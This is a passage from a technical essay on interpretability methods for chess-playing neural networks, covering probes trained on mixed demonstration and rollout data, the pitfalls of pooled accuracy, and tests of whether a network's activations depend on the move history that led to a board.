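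That conclusion would still need checking at other layers and with more training games, because the table describes one linear probe design at one layer. Real results are also unlikely to separate the causes this neatly, since a failing probe, a less accurate network and a change in frequencies can easily affect the same column.

### Training on a mixture

Training one probe on all three sources can make it less dependent on misleading correlations. In the earlier castling example, a rook on f1 correctly indicated castling in 95% of demonstrations and 80% of rollouts. A probe that relied on the rook would be wrong on 5% of its training positions if they were all demonstrations, but on 12.5% if half were rollouts. Training on the mixture therefore penalizes reliance on the rook more heavily, which favors learning the castling feature itself, provided that the network represents it. A mixed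 probe is also convenient when a single probe has to cover every kind of game.

A related technique from policy training is to add noise to the expert's actions. *MoCapAct* (2022), a dataset of simulated human movement, does this so that its recordings cover states an imitator would visit. A chess version could occasionally replace one of Stockfish's moves with a random one and let Stockfish continue. As with DAgger, this requires an expert who can respond to any position. Adding noise is an established way to improve training data for policies, but whether it improves probes is an open question.

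Mixing sources can also create a new shortcut. If White has castled in 70% of the demonstration positions and 40% of the rollout positions, a probe for castling can improve its accuracy by detecting which source a position came from. Giving each source the same proportion of castled positions in the training data removes this shortcut.

The main danger is reporting only a pooled accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each source, weighted by its share of the test set. Suppose a mixed probe gets 97% on demonstrations and 85% on off-distribution positions. If demonstrations make up 90% of the test set, the pooled accuracy is 95.8%, and a reader can't tell from it that off-distribution accuracy is only 85%.

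Lomasov and colleagues report only pooled scores for their combined training, but their other results allow a rough check. If the Strategic Test Suite's 1,500 positions divide evenly among its 15 themes, each concept has 100 standard positions and 40 from Chess960, so standard positions make up about 71% of the mixture. For the probes trained only on standard chess, averaging their scores on standard and Chess960 positions with these weights gives an estimate of how they would have scored on the mixture.

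| Probe type | Trained on standard chess only, estimated score on the mixture | Trained on both, reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| Logistic regression | 74.5% | 75.4% |
| All tokens | 60.4% | 64.1% |

By this estimate, combined training helped by 0.9 to 3.7 points, but the pooled scores don't show whether the gain came from Chess960 or standard positions. The logistic probe's accuracy on Chess960 could have risen from 69.3% to about 72.6% if its whole gain came from there, or stayed the same if the gain came from standard positions. The combined probes also had 40% more training examples than the standard probes, which could have helped even if every extra position had come from standard chess.

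These results are compatible with a benefit from mixing but only weakly support it. A better test would keep the number of training positions constant, vary only their sources, and report accuracy on each source separately.

### The same board through two histories

For a history-input policy, a gap between demonstrations and rollouts can come from the boards or from the moves that led to them. Comparing identical boards isolates the second cause. The researcher looks for boards that occur in both sources with the same side to move, castling rights, en passant possibilities and move number, but after different sequences of moves. The same probe then reads each board $j$ after an expert history $h_j^D$ and after a policy history $h_j^R$. If $c(h)$ is the share of squares it gets right, the effect of the history over $n$ boards is

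$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[c(h_j^{D}) - c(h_j^{R})\right].$$

Both readings of a board have the same correct answer, so label frequencies can't affect $\Delta$. We should expect some variation whenever the moves differ, so pairs of different expert histories for the same boards serve as a control. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel and leave an average near zero, so it helps to count how often the two readings disagree.

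No published study seems to have compared expert and policy histories in this way, but Davis and colleagues compared different human histories of the same board, using a chess network trained on Lichess games. From 200,000 move sequences, they kept the boards that at least ten sequences reached and measured the cosine similarity between activations for the same board. This similarity exceeded the average in the wider population of activations by 0.04 at the input, 0.54 at layer 7 and 0.70 at layer 12.

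They conclude that the activations don't depend on the path to the board, but the result supports only a weaker claim, that activations for the same board are much more alike than activations in general. Random pairs usually come from different stages of the game, so some of the similarity may reflect the move number. A stricter control would compare boards at the same move number that differ by only one piece. Even very similar activations can differ in ways that affect the policy. A probe could read the current location from Vafa and colleagues' shortest-route network 91% of the time, yet the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 for accepting the same continuations after different routes to the same state.

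In practice, boards rarely match beyond the opening, and drift has had little time to build up by then. Reordering the moves of a rollout could produce more matches. If a rollout begins 1.c4 d5 2.d4, the researcher can feed the policy 1.d4 d5 2.c4 instead and get the same board. Later in the game, a program could search for legal reorderings and choose the one to which a separate network trained on human games assigns the highest probability. But if the rollout contains a strange move, every reordering contains it too, so this method can test the effect of move order but not of unusual moves.
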